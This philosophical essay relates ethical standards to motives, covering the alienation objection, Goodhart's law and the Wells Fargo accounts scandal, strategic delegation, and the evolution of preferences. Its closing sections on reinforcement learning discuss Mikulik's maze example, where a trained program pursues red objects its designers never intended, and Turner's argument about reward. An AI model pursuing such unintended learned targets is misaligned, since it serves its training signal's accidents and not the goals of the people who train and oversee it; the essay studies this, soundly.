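Parfit's defence may save the theory and still leave the person who accepts it badly off. In "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976), Michael Stocker asks us to imagine that we are recovering in hospital, bored and restless, when Smith comes to visit. We tell him how kind he is, and he replies that he is only doing his duty. At first we take this for modesty, but as he keeps talking we realise that he means it and didn't come because he likes us.

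Stocker thinks that a good life requires harmony between a person's motives and her reasons, meaning what she values and what she thinks justifies her acts. He argues that the main modern ethical theories, including utilitarianism, make this harmony either impossible or not worth having. If she takes her motives from the theory, she becomes like Smith and loses friendship and love, which are among the best things in life. If she doesn't, she can have friends, but her motives don't match her reasons. He thinks something is wrong with a person who is never moved by what she most values, even if her acts all turn out well.

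This is a serious objection to John, who has the motives that Stocker describes. It is less serious for Juan, who can tell Linda that he loves her and also explain why he thinks it is good for people to live as they do, without taking either back. Railton argues that Juan can love Linda for her own sake even if he would give up that love under some conditions. He says that denying this confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. Someone can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although he can put at most one of them first if the two commitments conflict.

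Cocking and Oakley (1995) disagree with Railton because they think that whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions that govern it, including those under which a person would end it. Changing Juan's motives therefore doesn't help if his governing condition is still consequentialist. Most commitments are conditional, as Railton says, and a woman who would leave her husband if he became cruel may still love him. But her condition concerns what happens between the two of them. Juan's condition for staying with Linda could stop being met even if nothing had changed between them, because he had learned of people far away whom he could help only by leaving her.

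Railton's partial answer is that the best commitments, by his standard, are firm enough that people keep them even when breaking them would do somewhat more good, so Juan would not leave at the first news of a famine. He also notes that people often love each other partly for their moral character. In ordinary circumstances this would probably satisfy Linda. But if enough good would come of it, a sophisticated consequentialist would want to become the kind of man who leaves. Whether that ruins the marriage depends on how remote the possibility is.

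*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, offers a different reply that doesn't separate the standard from the motive. On this view, direct concern for particular people can be part of a straightforwardly utilitarian motive. Caring about the general good would then just mean caring about Anne, Linda and everyone else, each for their own sake. If this is right, one concept can serve as both standard and motive, and Anne is no longer a mere opportunity for doing good. But the reply gives John no reason to care more about Anne than about a stranger, which she presumably wants him to do.

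### A standard that nobody may consult

Bentham asked his rivals what use a principle could be if nobody had a motive to follow it. The same question applies to a utilitarian who advises people not to think like utilitarians. Bernard Williams thought consequentialism was in grave trouble if it had to "usher itself from the scene" in large areas of life.

In everyday cases the question is easy to answer. The tennis player checks his results after the season, and Juan has thought about whether his way of life is defensible. Mill said that complaining there is no time to calculate is like saying nobody can live as a Christian because there isn't time to read the whole Bible before every act. People have had all of history to learn that murder and theft make others unhappy, and they can rely on rules that sum up this experience.

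Railton also considers an extreme case in which a demon punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people don't follow Kant's morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should stop believing it. Both philosophers hold that such a theory could still be true. Whether an act is right is a separate question from whether it would be good for people to believe that it is, and the same distinction applies to theories on other subjects.

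One objection is that a moral theory, unlike theories on other subjects, must be something people can publicly recognize and teach, because they use it to justify themselves to each other. Many philosophers, including John Rawls, have held this view. Railton replies that this requirement begs the question because it exempts teaching and adopting moral theories from being judged by their consequences. Another worry is that a secret standard would let some people manipulate others. Railton answers that no decision procedure is guaranteed to avoid such effects.

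He is right that there is no guarantee, but secrecy also creates problems. People who don't know the standard others use to manage their beliefs cannot object that those others have applied it wrongly. Once everyone has forgotten the standard, nobody can notice when it no longer justifies their ignorance of it. If the demon died, the Kantians would carry on as before. Objective consequentialism, Railton's name for the claim that the best act is the one with the best outcome, might still be true in that world, but it would guide nobody. The defence is much stronger for standards that people can stop thinking about and later return to.

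### Profit and survival

Economists found that a standard can shape what people do even if nobody consults it. In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian objected to the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, and these ranges overlap, so "choose the most profitable action" gives a manager no definite instruction. But firms that make profits stay open while those that make losses eventually close, whatever their owners were trying to do. Realized profit is therefore the standard of success that determines which firms survive, even if nobody aims at it.

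Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the travellers will be after a day, although none of them chose that road for a good reason. If the petrol is moved to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even if no traveller changes her mind. Similarly, if wages rise, an industry may come to use less labour even if every manager says truthfully that he never adjusts his workforce, because the firms that already used less labour are more likely to survive.

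Milton Friedman argued more boldly, in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), that economists can predict what firms do by supposing that they maximize expected returns with full knowledge of their costs and demand. He compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player works out the geometry, or the positions of leaves on a tree by supposing that each leaf tried to get as much sunlight as possible. Part of his reason, similar to Alchian's, was that a firm that behaved very differently would probably not last long.

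The two arguments support different conclusions. Alchian's lets us infer that what the surviving firms did was profitable enough to keep them going in the conditions they faced. They may not have made as much as they could have, since a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. They may not have been skilful either. If half the firms in an industry failed at random every year, one in 1,024 would still last ten years. Friedman infers from survival that firms come close to maximizing profit, which requires further assumptions. Sidney Winter pointed out in 1964 that, for this to hold, some firms must already be behaving in nearly the best way and must keep doing so for long enough to grow at the others' expense. If conditions change faster than that, the survivors may be far from the maximum.

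We can't learn from either argument what the people in a firm want. Friedman's "as if" can make this easy to forget, and in stable conditions forgetting it may do no harm. Suppose two shopkeepers charge the same low prices, one because her rival would otherwise take her customers and the other because he likes his neighbours. Both survive, and the same formula predicts their prices. When the rival shop closes, she raises her prices and he doesn't. To predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, we need to know its aims as well as the standard it has met so far. Unlike both shopkeepers, Juan accepts the standard himself and would change course if he saw that he was failing it, whereas a firm that has met Alchian's standard by luck will carry on until its money runs out.

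### Making the measure a target

People can do well by a standard without aiming at it, but managers often tell them to aim at whatever measures their success. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. He was thinking of the relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

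The American bank Wells Fargo counted how many of its products each household held. A customer with several accounts had usually chosen them because the bank suited her, so the count was reasonable evidence of how well the bank served its customers and how long they would stay. The bank then gave branch staff demanding sales goals, with a slogan of eight products per household, and tied their pay and jobs to meeting them. Many employees met their goals by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported that, by the bank's own analysis, staff had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers might not have authorized.

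These are upper estimates, since the analysis could not show that every account was fake. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to about 3.5 million. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees, and it paid $185 million in penalties. The deposit accounts had brought in only about $2 million in fees, so the staff had raised the measure at great cost to the bank and its customers.

The bank's problem was different from the tennis player's. He aimed at what he really valued, which was winning, but concentrating on it made him win less, so thinking less about it would have helped him. The bank's employees were very successful at raising the number of accounts, but that number had only ever been evidence of something else, and it stopped being evidence when people found another way to raise it. The bank needed a better target or none, and in the autumn of 2016 it abolished the sales goals.

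"Law" is too strong a word for what Goodhart noticed, because how much a measure worsens when it becomes a target depends on how easily people can improve their score without producing what it was supposed to measure. A sprinter who aims to lower her time over 100 metres can do it only by running faster, so her time is as good a measure of her speed as it was before.

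## Games in which pursuing something else scores better

The tennis player who stopped thinking about winning won more often because his own play improved. Pursuing something else can also help because of how other people respond. Schelling's man, for example, took his drug only for its effect on the robber.

Game theorists study situations in which each person's result depends on what everyone does. They assign each player a number for each possible outcome, called her payoff. Like "utility", this word is ambiguous. It can mean her material payoff, which is the score she gets, such as profit, money or surviving offspring, or it can mean the value of her utility function, which represents the preferences that drive her choices. Many models use one function for both. A well-informed person choosing alone will get at least as much material payoff by maximizing it as by maximizing anything else,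 but when other people know what she is after, she may get more by maximizing something else.

### Two firms and a bonus

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 15 minus the total number of units they make, and each unit costs 3 to produce. If firm 1 makes *q*₁ units and firm 2 makes *q*₂, firm 1's profit is

π₁ = (15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁ − 3*q*₁ = (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁

For any given output of firm 2, firm 1's profit is greatest where 12 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ = 0, so firm 1 makes (12 − *q*₂)/2 units. Likewise, firm 2 makes (12 − *q*₁)/2. Only outputs of 4 and 4 satisfy both equations. The price is then 7, and each firm earns 4 per unit on 4 units, for a profit of 16. Neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

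Now suppose firm 1 visibly maximizes its profit plus 3 for every unit it sells. The added 3 changes only the firm's aim, and its material payoff is still its profit. It now maximizes (15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, so it makes (15 − *q*₂)/2 units, while firm 2 still makes (12 − *q*₁)/2. Substituting the second expression into the first gives *q*₁ = 4.5 + *q*₁/4, so firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3. The price is 6, and the firms earn 18 and 9. Because the bonus happens to equal the cost of a unit, firm 1 is maximizing its revenue, and it makes more profit than it did when it maximized profit alone.

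If firm 2 had stayed at 4 units, firm 1 would have reduced its profit from 16 to 12 by raising its output from 4 to 6. But firm 2 expects firm 1, which is so keen on sales, to produce a lot, which would lower the price, so firm 2 cuts its own output to 3. That raises the price by 1 on each of firm 1's 6 units, bringing firm 1's profit to 18.

If firm 2 cannot see the bonus, it keeps making 4 units. Firm 1 then makes (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5 units, the price falls to 5.5, and firm 1 earns 2.5 × 5.5 = 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by maximizing profit.

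Firm 2 must also believe that firm 1 will act on the bonus. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1's most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. If firm 2 suspects that firm 1 will then drop the bonus, it has no reason to cut its output to 3. The bonus therefore has to be hard to undo as well as visible, just as Schelling's man could not stop the drug's effects at will.

Firm 2 can adopt a bonus too. With bonuses of *t*₁ and *t*₂, firm 1 makes 4 + (2*t*₁ − *t*₂)/3 units and earns 4 − (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/3 on each. Its profit is the product of the two, which is greatest when *t*₁ = 3 − *t*₂/4. The best bonus against a rival without one is therefore 3. If both firms choose their best bonus given the other's, each chooses 2.4, makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52.

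| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 4 and 4 | 7 | 16 and 16 |
| Firm 1 has a visible bonus of 3 | 6 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 9 |
| Firm 1 has a bonus of 3 that firm 2 can't see | 5.5 and 4 | 5.5 | 13.75 and 10 |
| Both have a visible bonus of 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 5.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

### Managers who care about sales

An owner who wants profit can give her firm a different aim by hiring a manager and paying him partly for sales, which economists call strategic delegation. In John Vickers's 1985 version, managers care about output as well as profit, as in the example. In Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and in Steven Sklivas's version from the same year, owners reward managers for revenue, which has a similar effect. A manager who counts all of the revenue but only a fifth of the costs behaves exactly like one with a bonus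 of 2.4 per unit.

Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by choosing quantities, each owner will pay her manager more for an extra unit than that unit adds to profit. She will do this less if she is uncertain about costs when she writes the contract, and more if the two firms' costs tend to rise and fall together. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners will pay managers less for an extra unit than it adds to profit. When one firm raises its price, its rival can more safely raise its price too, so each owner wants a manager who is less eager for sales than she is.

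Both owners can gain from delegation in the price version, but both lose from it in the quantity version. The following table shows their profits, with firm 1's first, if each owner either pays the bonus of 2.4 or pays none.

| | Firm 2 pays no bonus | Firm 2 pays a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 pays no bonus | 16 and 16 | 10.24 and 17.92 |
| Firm 1 pays a bonus | 17.92 and 10.24 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

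Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both pay it than when neither does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm can therefore earn more profit by pursuing something other than profit, given what its rival pursues.

### Which preferences survive

Firms and people could also acquire such aims without anyone choosing them. Since the early 1990s, economists have built models in which players act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. Players who earn more have more children or more imitators.

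The most general result of this kind comes from Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*. A player in their model maximizes a perceived payoff

*U*(*x*₁, *x*₂, τ) = Π(*x*₁, *x*₂) + *B*(*x*₁, *x*₂, τ)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two players' actions and Π is her material payoff. *B* is what they call a disposition, and τ is its degree. The disposition might be altruism, spite, concern for status or a fondness for sales. When τ is zero, she cares only about her material payoff. Players meet in random pairs, know each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium, and those with higher material payoffs become more common.

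Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every such game, and for almost every disposition, a player whose opponent lacks the disposition gets a higher material payoff with some degree of it than with none. Selection therefore does not lead to a population of players who simply maximize their material payoffs.

A bonus of 0.3 in the duopoly shows why. It leads firm 1 to make 4.2 units instead of 4. If firm 2 did not react, this would lower firm 1's profit by only 0.04, because profit hardly changes near its maximum. But firm 2 cuts its output by 0.1, which adds 0.42 to firm 1's profit. Halving the bonus reduces the loss to a quarter but the gain only to about half. A small enough bias in the right direction therefore raises a player's score, unless the other player's reaction makes no difference to it.

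The claim about "almost every disposition" is less strange than it sounds, because the theorem treats altruism and spite as positive and negative degrees of one disposition, and if a little altruism helps a player, a little spite usually hurts her. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, determine which direction survives from three facts about a small bias: whether it leads the player to do more or less of something, whether the other player responds by doing more or less, and whether she gains or loses when the other player does more. In the duopoly, a taste for sales makes firm 1 produce more, its rival responds by producing less, and firm 1 gains, so selection favours the taste. In the price version, a taste for sales makes a firm charge less, its rival responds by charging less too, and the firm loses, so selection favours a distaste for sales.

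A firm that wants profit but always overestimates the price by 3 produces exactly as much as a firm with a bonus of 3. The same behaviour can therefore come from an unusual aim or from an ordinary aim and a false belief. Heifetz and colleagues interpret their own duopoly example in the second way and conclude that selection can favour overconfidence. Studies have found overconfidence among judges, doctors, engineers and entrepreneurs, which fits the theory, but people could be overconfident for many other reasons.

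The result counts against Friedman's argument about surviving firms, but not against Alchian's more modest one. In the duopoly, the more profitable firms still survive, but they are the ones that aim at something other than maximum profit. The effect should be small in a market with thousands of sellers. If one wheat farmer enjoys growing wheat and grows more of it, the others won't grow less in response, so she only lowers her own profit. The theorem also requires that players can vary their choices by small amounts. In a prisoner's dilemma with only two options, a slight fondness for cooperating doesn't change a player's choice, because defecting is still more attractive.

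### When nobody can see what others want

These models assume that people know what others want. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined this assumption in "Evolution of Preferences" (2007), which allows any preferences over outcomes to appear by mutation. When players can see each other's preferences, a population is stable only if its members could not do better on average by all behaving differently. Suppose everyone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, as owners do when they pay the bonus. Mutants could appear who cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. They would do as well as the defectors when playing against them, and better when playing against one another.

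When players can't see each other's preferences, such mutants can't recognize each other. A stable population must then play a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, so its members behave as if they cared only about those payoffs.

The first of these findings seems to conflict with the duopoly, where selection leads both firms to earn 11.52 although they could earn 16. They earn less because Heifetz and colleagues let only the size of the bonus vary in their example. If every kind of preference could arise, some mutants would be able to restrain themselves when they met each other.

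Most real cases lie somewhere between full visibility and none. Heifetz and colleagues work out what happens in their example if players see each other's preferences in some encounters but not in others. With the numbers used here, and with ρ as the share of encounters in which they can't see them, the bonus that survives is

*t* = 24(1 − ρ)/(10 − ρ)

This is 2.4 if preferences are always visible, about 1.3 if they are visible half the time, about 0.26 if they are visible one time in ten, and zero if they never are. The proof covers only products that are close but imperfect substitutes, though the same calculation works for identical ones.

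People can also fake their preferences. A player would profit most by appearing to have a strong taste for sales while actually maximizing profit. If everyone could do this at no cost, nobody would believe the appearance. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions are hard to fake because their signs, such as blushing after a lie, are automatic. When Heifetz and colleagues add a cost of deception to their example, the bias that survives is smaller than under full visibility, and the players look more biased than they are. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) lets skill at deception evolve together with preferences. Under mild assumptions, an outcome that is best for the group is stable only if a player would gain less by deviating from it than the effective cost of deception. How far selection has shaped human preferences in this way therefore depends on how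 well our ancestors could detect each other's true preferences, which we cannot learn from the models.

### Happiness with a moving benchmark

Evolution might also give people an aim other than fitness for reasons unrelated to rivals. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) models happiness by comparing evolution to an employer who designs a worker's pay. The worker is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. Selection favours people who gather more, but it cannot fix in advance which tree she should climb, because only she can see where the fruit is. It can only shape a happiness function *V*, which sets how happy each amount of fruit *y* makes her. She then chooses whatever gives her the highest expected happiness. The amount she gathers depends partly on her choice and partly on luck.

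If she could compare options perfectly, any happiness function that always rises with fruit would work, including a proportional one. Rayo and Becker add two limits. The brain can produce only so much happiness or misery, so *V* has to lie between a minimum and a maximum, which we can call 0 and 1. She also can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

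Suppose she could gather anything from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit. Today the best tree yields 50 on average and the next best yields 48, and both yields are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If her happiness is proportional to the fruit she gathers, the trees offer expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.48. If she can't detect differences smaller than 0.05, she may well climb the wrong tree. Suppose instead that she is completely happy with 50 pieces or more and completely unhappy with fewer. The best tree then gives her a 50% chance of happiness and the other about a 34% chance, a difference she can easily detect.

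Rayo and Becker prove that under these limits the best function is always a step of this kind. As the smallest difference she can detect shrinks, the best position for the step approaches the amount she can expect to gather if she chooses as well as possible. The function differs from fitness because it uses the whole range of happiness for the comparison she has to make today. A proportional function uses most of that range for amounts of fruit that she is very unlikely to get.

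But a benchmark that works in one season may be useless in the next. A woman with a benchmark of 50 would be delighted with either of the two best trees when they yield 80 and 78, and miserable with either when they yield 20 and 18. Her benchmark therefore has to change with her prospects. What she gathered last time is a good guide to what she can gather now if her yields tend to persist, so she gets used to her circumstances. What her neighbours gather is also a good guide if good and bad seasons affect everyone, so she compares herself with them.

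In one version of the model, her benchmark is the amount she gathered last season plus the change in her neighbours' average since then. Suppose she gathered 40 last season while they gathered 60, and this season they gather 70. Her benchmark rises to 50. If her neighbours then stay at 70 and she stays at 40, it falls back to 40 the season after. In this model, her neighbours' wealth makes her unhappy only when it has just increased.

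The jump from misery to delight becomes a smoother curve if extreme feelings strain the body, or if the woman knows things about her prospects that her benchmark doesn't reflect. The model also assumes that people choose what they expect to make them happiest, but the surveys of jobs and hospital posts suggest that they often don't. Someone who wanted to be happy over her whole life might have a reason to hold back today, because success raises tomorrow's benchmark. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not notice this.

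If the model is even roughly right, feelings are a poor measure of how well off people are when their circumstances differ. A woman who always chooses the best tree is happy half the time, both in a season when that tree yields 20 pieces of fruit and in one when it yields 80. Her happiness is well suited to helping her choose between two trees, but we couldn't use it to tell which season was better for her.

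### Gauthier and Binmore on the prisoner's dilemma

In these examples, an owner chooses a manager's aims, or selection shapes a person's. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person can shape her own aims in a similar way. He holds that value is the measure of considered preferences, which are those a person keeps after experience and reflection and shows in both her words and her choices. On this view nothing else makes an outcome good for her, but he denies that a rational person chooses each act to maximize value.

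Gauthier contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for her given what she expects others to do, so she defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she does better than she would if nobody cooperated, and otherwise defects. Gauthier argues that if people can read each other's character reasonably well, constrained maximizers satisfy their own preferences better than straightforward maximizers do, because constrained maximizers can cooperate with each other.

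We can test this on the owners in the bonus game, assuming for now that they care only about profit. Suppose a share *r* of owners are constrained. When two of them meet, let *p* be the chance that they recognize each other and neither pays the bonus. When a constrained owner meets a straightforward one, let *q* be the chance that she mistakes him for one of her own kind, so that he pays the bonus and she doesn't. Otherwise both pay it and earn 11.52. Their average profits are:

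- constrained: 11.52 + 4.48*rp* − 1.28(1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward: 11.52 + 6.4*rq*

If half of all owners are constrained, the constrained owners do better on average when *p* is more than about 1.7 times *q*. If only one in ten is constrained, *p* has to be more than four times *q*. Constrained maximizers have to be better judges of character when there are few of them, though they don't need to be perfect.

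Parfit could accept all of this. On his view, it may be rational to become a constrained maximizer, as it was rational for Schelling's man to take the drug, but it doesn't follow that acting as one is rational. A constrained owner who goes without the bonus still gives up profit. Gauthier replies that if it was rational to adopt the disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the argument at an earlier step. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he insists that a player's payoffs already include everything she cares about. If an owner refuses to pay the bonus because she gave her word, or because she would hate to ruin her rival, the profits in the table are not her payoffs. We have to replace them with numbers that are, and the new game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If the numbers in the table are her payoffs, she will pay the bonus, because Binmore defines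 payoffs by what she would choose, and so a rational player cannot, by definition, cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore also objects to the idea that people can simply choose a disposition and let others see it. If they can, choosing the disposition is a move in a larger game, and we should analyse that game instead. We would have to explain how others see the disposition and what stops its owner from abandoning it later. Firm 1, for example, would then like to drop its bonus and make 4.5 units.

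Strategic delegation fits Binmore's account well. The owner maximizes profit when she writes the contract, the manager maximizes his pay when he sets output, and neither acts against their own payoff. Gauthier needs one person to be both owner and manager. She has to choose a disposition for the sake of what she values, then act on it even when doing something else would get her more of what she values. Binmore is right that Gauthier needs to explain what holds her to that disposition, since she has only her own character and no contract like the manager's.

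But Binmore's definition does not show that such a person is impossible. If preferences are judgements about which outcome is better, as Hausman thinks, then someone can judge one outcome better and still keep a promise that leads to another. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1974 that two people in a prisoner's dilemma may both do better, by their real preferences, if they act as if they had different ones. Binmore cannot say this, because he defines people's real preferences as the ones they act on.

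Binmore's usage is consistent, but it means that payoffs no longer measure how well a player has done by any other standard. Suppose an owner keeps her promise not to pay the bonus, her rival breaks his, and she would have kept hers even if she had known he would break his. She earns 10.24 when she could have earned 11.52. By Binmore's definition, she still got the higher payoff, because she chose it. We can say that honesty cost her 1.28 only if we count profit instead.

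## Reward and learned goals in formal models of agents

Gauthier and Binmore disagree about what a rational player does with her preferences, but both start with players who already have some. Reinforcement learning starts with a program that has none yet and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The program need not end up pursuing reward, just as a person who maximizes utility need not want utility, though it is natural to suppose otherwise.

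### Reward, return, value and policy

Suppose a robot learning to clear up litter receives a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for dropping something in the bin. If it carries a wrapper from the hall to the kitchen, crosses the kitchen and drops the wrapper in the bin, its rewards are −1, −1 and 10.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

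*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, this run has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

The robot acts according to a policy, which gives the probability that it will take each possible action in each situation. The value function gives the average return from each situation if the robot follows its policy from there. The robot doesn't know these averages, so it keeps estimates and corrects them from experience. Suppose it values the hall at 2 and the kitchen at 6. It moves from the hall to the kitchen and receives −1, which suggests that the hall is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. That is 2.4 more than its old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.5, it corrects half of the error, so its new estimate for the hall is 3.2.

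The robot can then improve its policy by choosing actions that lead to places with higher values. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if the return that followed it was better than usual.

Reward measures how well a single step went, and return how well a whole run went. The value function forecasts the return and, despite its name, doesn't measure whether anything is good for the robot or its owner. What the robot pursues depends on its policy. If it still carries litter to the bin after someone has moved the bin, its target state is presumably litter in the bin. But none of the four definitions mentions a target state, so we have to infer it from the robot's behaviour or from what goes on inside it.

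### How agents acquire their targets

The author of *Two Notions of a Goal* worried about how people acquire their preferences. Written out, his argument has four steps:

1. Human beings acquire most of their target states by learning.
2. To learn which states to pursue, a learner needs a score on which some states do better than others.
3. A utility function derived from a person's preferences among target states cannot be that score, because she has to acquire those preferences first.
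4. So learning requires a separate success metric, such as reward.

The author supports the first premise by saying that babies are born with very few target states, such as suckling. Stigler and Becker offer economists a way to resist this premise. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), they try to explain behaviour by assuming that tastes do not change over time and are much the same in everyone. On their account, people use time, goods and skill to produce the few basic things they ultimately want, such as the appreciation of music. Concerts and records are means to that appreciation. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and a practised listener three. A woman who listens a lot will come to get more from each hour, so she may start going to concerts every week although her basic tastes have not changed.

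This is less of an alternative than it seems. She still learned to pursue concerts because they satisfied her basic tastes, which therefore serve as the measure of success. Stigler and Becker do use a single utility function, in which appreciation is both what she ultimately wants and the measure of how well she is doing. But nobody can observe units of appreciation, so an economist could explain almost any new taste as a new skill. A religious conversion could be explained the same way, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against the explanation.

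The second premise is true of the robot but may not be true of every learner. Children pick up many aims by copying their parents. A reader of Ngo's *On Goal-Models* points out that a program can also learn by prediction. Suppose we train a program on records of many games until it can predict the players' moves. If it then always plays the move it would expect from a player who goes on to win, it will play fairly well. Training scored the accuracy of the program's predictions, but nothing ever scored a position as good or bad.

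The third premise is plainly true of a person's first wants but less obvious for later ones. The man who took up cricket because his friends enjoyed it already wanted to enjoy himself, and a utility function that represented this want could explain how he came to care whether his team won. But every such explanation relies on an earlier want, so the first wants must come from something else.

The argument therefore gives good reason to think that utility cannot explain all of a person's wants, and that some other process must have shaped them. It doesn't show that the person uses a score when she acts. The author believes that agents like us do use one, partly because of a hypothesis in neuroscience that the brain compares options in a common currency, and partly because we keep learning throughout our lives. A program whose training has ended can simply pursue the targets it has, but someone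 who is still learning has to decide when to pursue her present targets and when to look for better ones.

Suppose a woman will buy ice cream on each of the next ten days. Each visit to her usual kiosk is worth 6 to her. Each visit to a new one is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, which averages 4.4. If she likes the new kiosk she can keep going back, and if she doesn't she can return to the old one. Trying the new kiosk first is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (2 + 54) = 69.2 over the ten days, compared with 60 if she never tries it. She can't make this calculation with only a list of the things she wants, because she has to weigh a present target against the chance of finding a better one.

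This is a good reason to think that a learner needs a common scale to explore well. But many agents explore badly. For example, programmers often make a robot try a random action one time in ten, which lets it explore without weighing anything.

The essay adds that reward is evidence of value, not value itself, much as visual depth cues are evidence of distance. This departs from the usual view in reinforcement learning, where reward defines success. It fits the case of the woman who digests milk badly, because on this view the reward signal from her ice cream has misled her, as a trick of perspective might. But we can check apparent distances with a tape measure. To treat reward as evidence in the same way, we would need an account of the value it is evidence of, and the essay doesn't give one. The litter robot contains no further quantity that its reward could represent correctly or incorrectly.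 When its owner says the reward was wrong, she means that it didn't match what she wanted.

### Mikulik and Turner on what reward does

Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) had already drawn a similar distinction between what a system is optimised for and what it is optimising for. Evolution optimised people for replication, but people don't pursue replication. If they did, many more of them would donate sperm and eggs. Engineers optimise bottle caps to keep bottles shut, but the caps don't pursue anything. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely for whatever a system pursues, which is almost the opposite of how a welfare economist uses it.

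Suppose trainers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit is a red door. After training ends, they put the program in new mazes where the doors are blue and there are red objects lying around. The program might find the blue doors or walk into walls, but it might also navigate skilfully to the red objects. In that case, its training gave it the ability to navigate mazes and a target that nobody intended. During training, it would have earned the same rewards as a program that was looking for doors.

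Mikulik also argues more directly that a policy cannot be pursuing reward. The policy chooses each action without access to the reward, which the learning algorithm uses only between actions to adjust the policy, and nobody can pursue something they have no direct access to. This last claim is too strong. A man can want his grandchildren to finish school after his death, although he will never find out whether they do. He only needs to be able to think about it. In the same way, a policy could represent reward and pursue it, as Mikulik's own conclusion allows.

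Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) predicts when an agent will learn to pursue reward itself. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that seeing her friends would be fun or that the pizza shop is nearby. If none of these thoughts was about reward, she doesn't become any keener on reward. She might if she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward, and he expects that training usually won't produce such agents.

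Turner argues that although training selects agents for high reward, the resulting agents need not pursue reward, because the process selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot gets its reward only when litter goes into the bin, training equally favours a robot that wants the litter in the bin and one that wants the reward. Similarly, Alchian's conclusion about surviving firms does not establish their owners' motives.

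Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that the proofs require the agent to try every action in every situation, and jokes that a person who learned this way would end up crossing the world to take cocaine. Real agents never try most of the actions available to them. Turner later limited his argument to policy-gradient methods, which do not compute values for every action the agent might take.

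Turner further claims that reward is a cause that changes the agent and doesn't express how good an outcome is at all. This seems right as an account of what reward does inside the algorithm, but the designer who chose the numbers may still have meant them as a measure of how good outcomes are. The litter robot's owner, for example, gave it 10 for using the bin and −1 for each move because she cares more about litter than about battery power.

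He admits that some people value reward for its own sake. He guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is in tension with his general view if pleasure is anything like reward, though he says he doesn't know how the two are related. Most of the people asked about the experience machine made the opposite choice, but using the machine would mean giving up their real lives, which is much more than giving up a slice of pizza.

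### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives, called the reward. In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence. A squirrel that gets as much food as possible has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and plan for winter, so a good enough learner could acquire all these abilities from one simple reward.

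Neither claim implies that a trained agent wants reward. Sutton's hypothesis is about how we can represent goals, like the theorem that anyone with consistent preferences maximizes expected utility. Silver and colleagues' claim is about what learning can produce. The program that looked for red objects learned to solve mazes from a simple reward, as they would predict, but it did not pursue what the reward was for.

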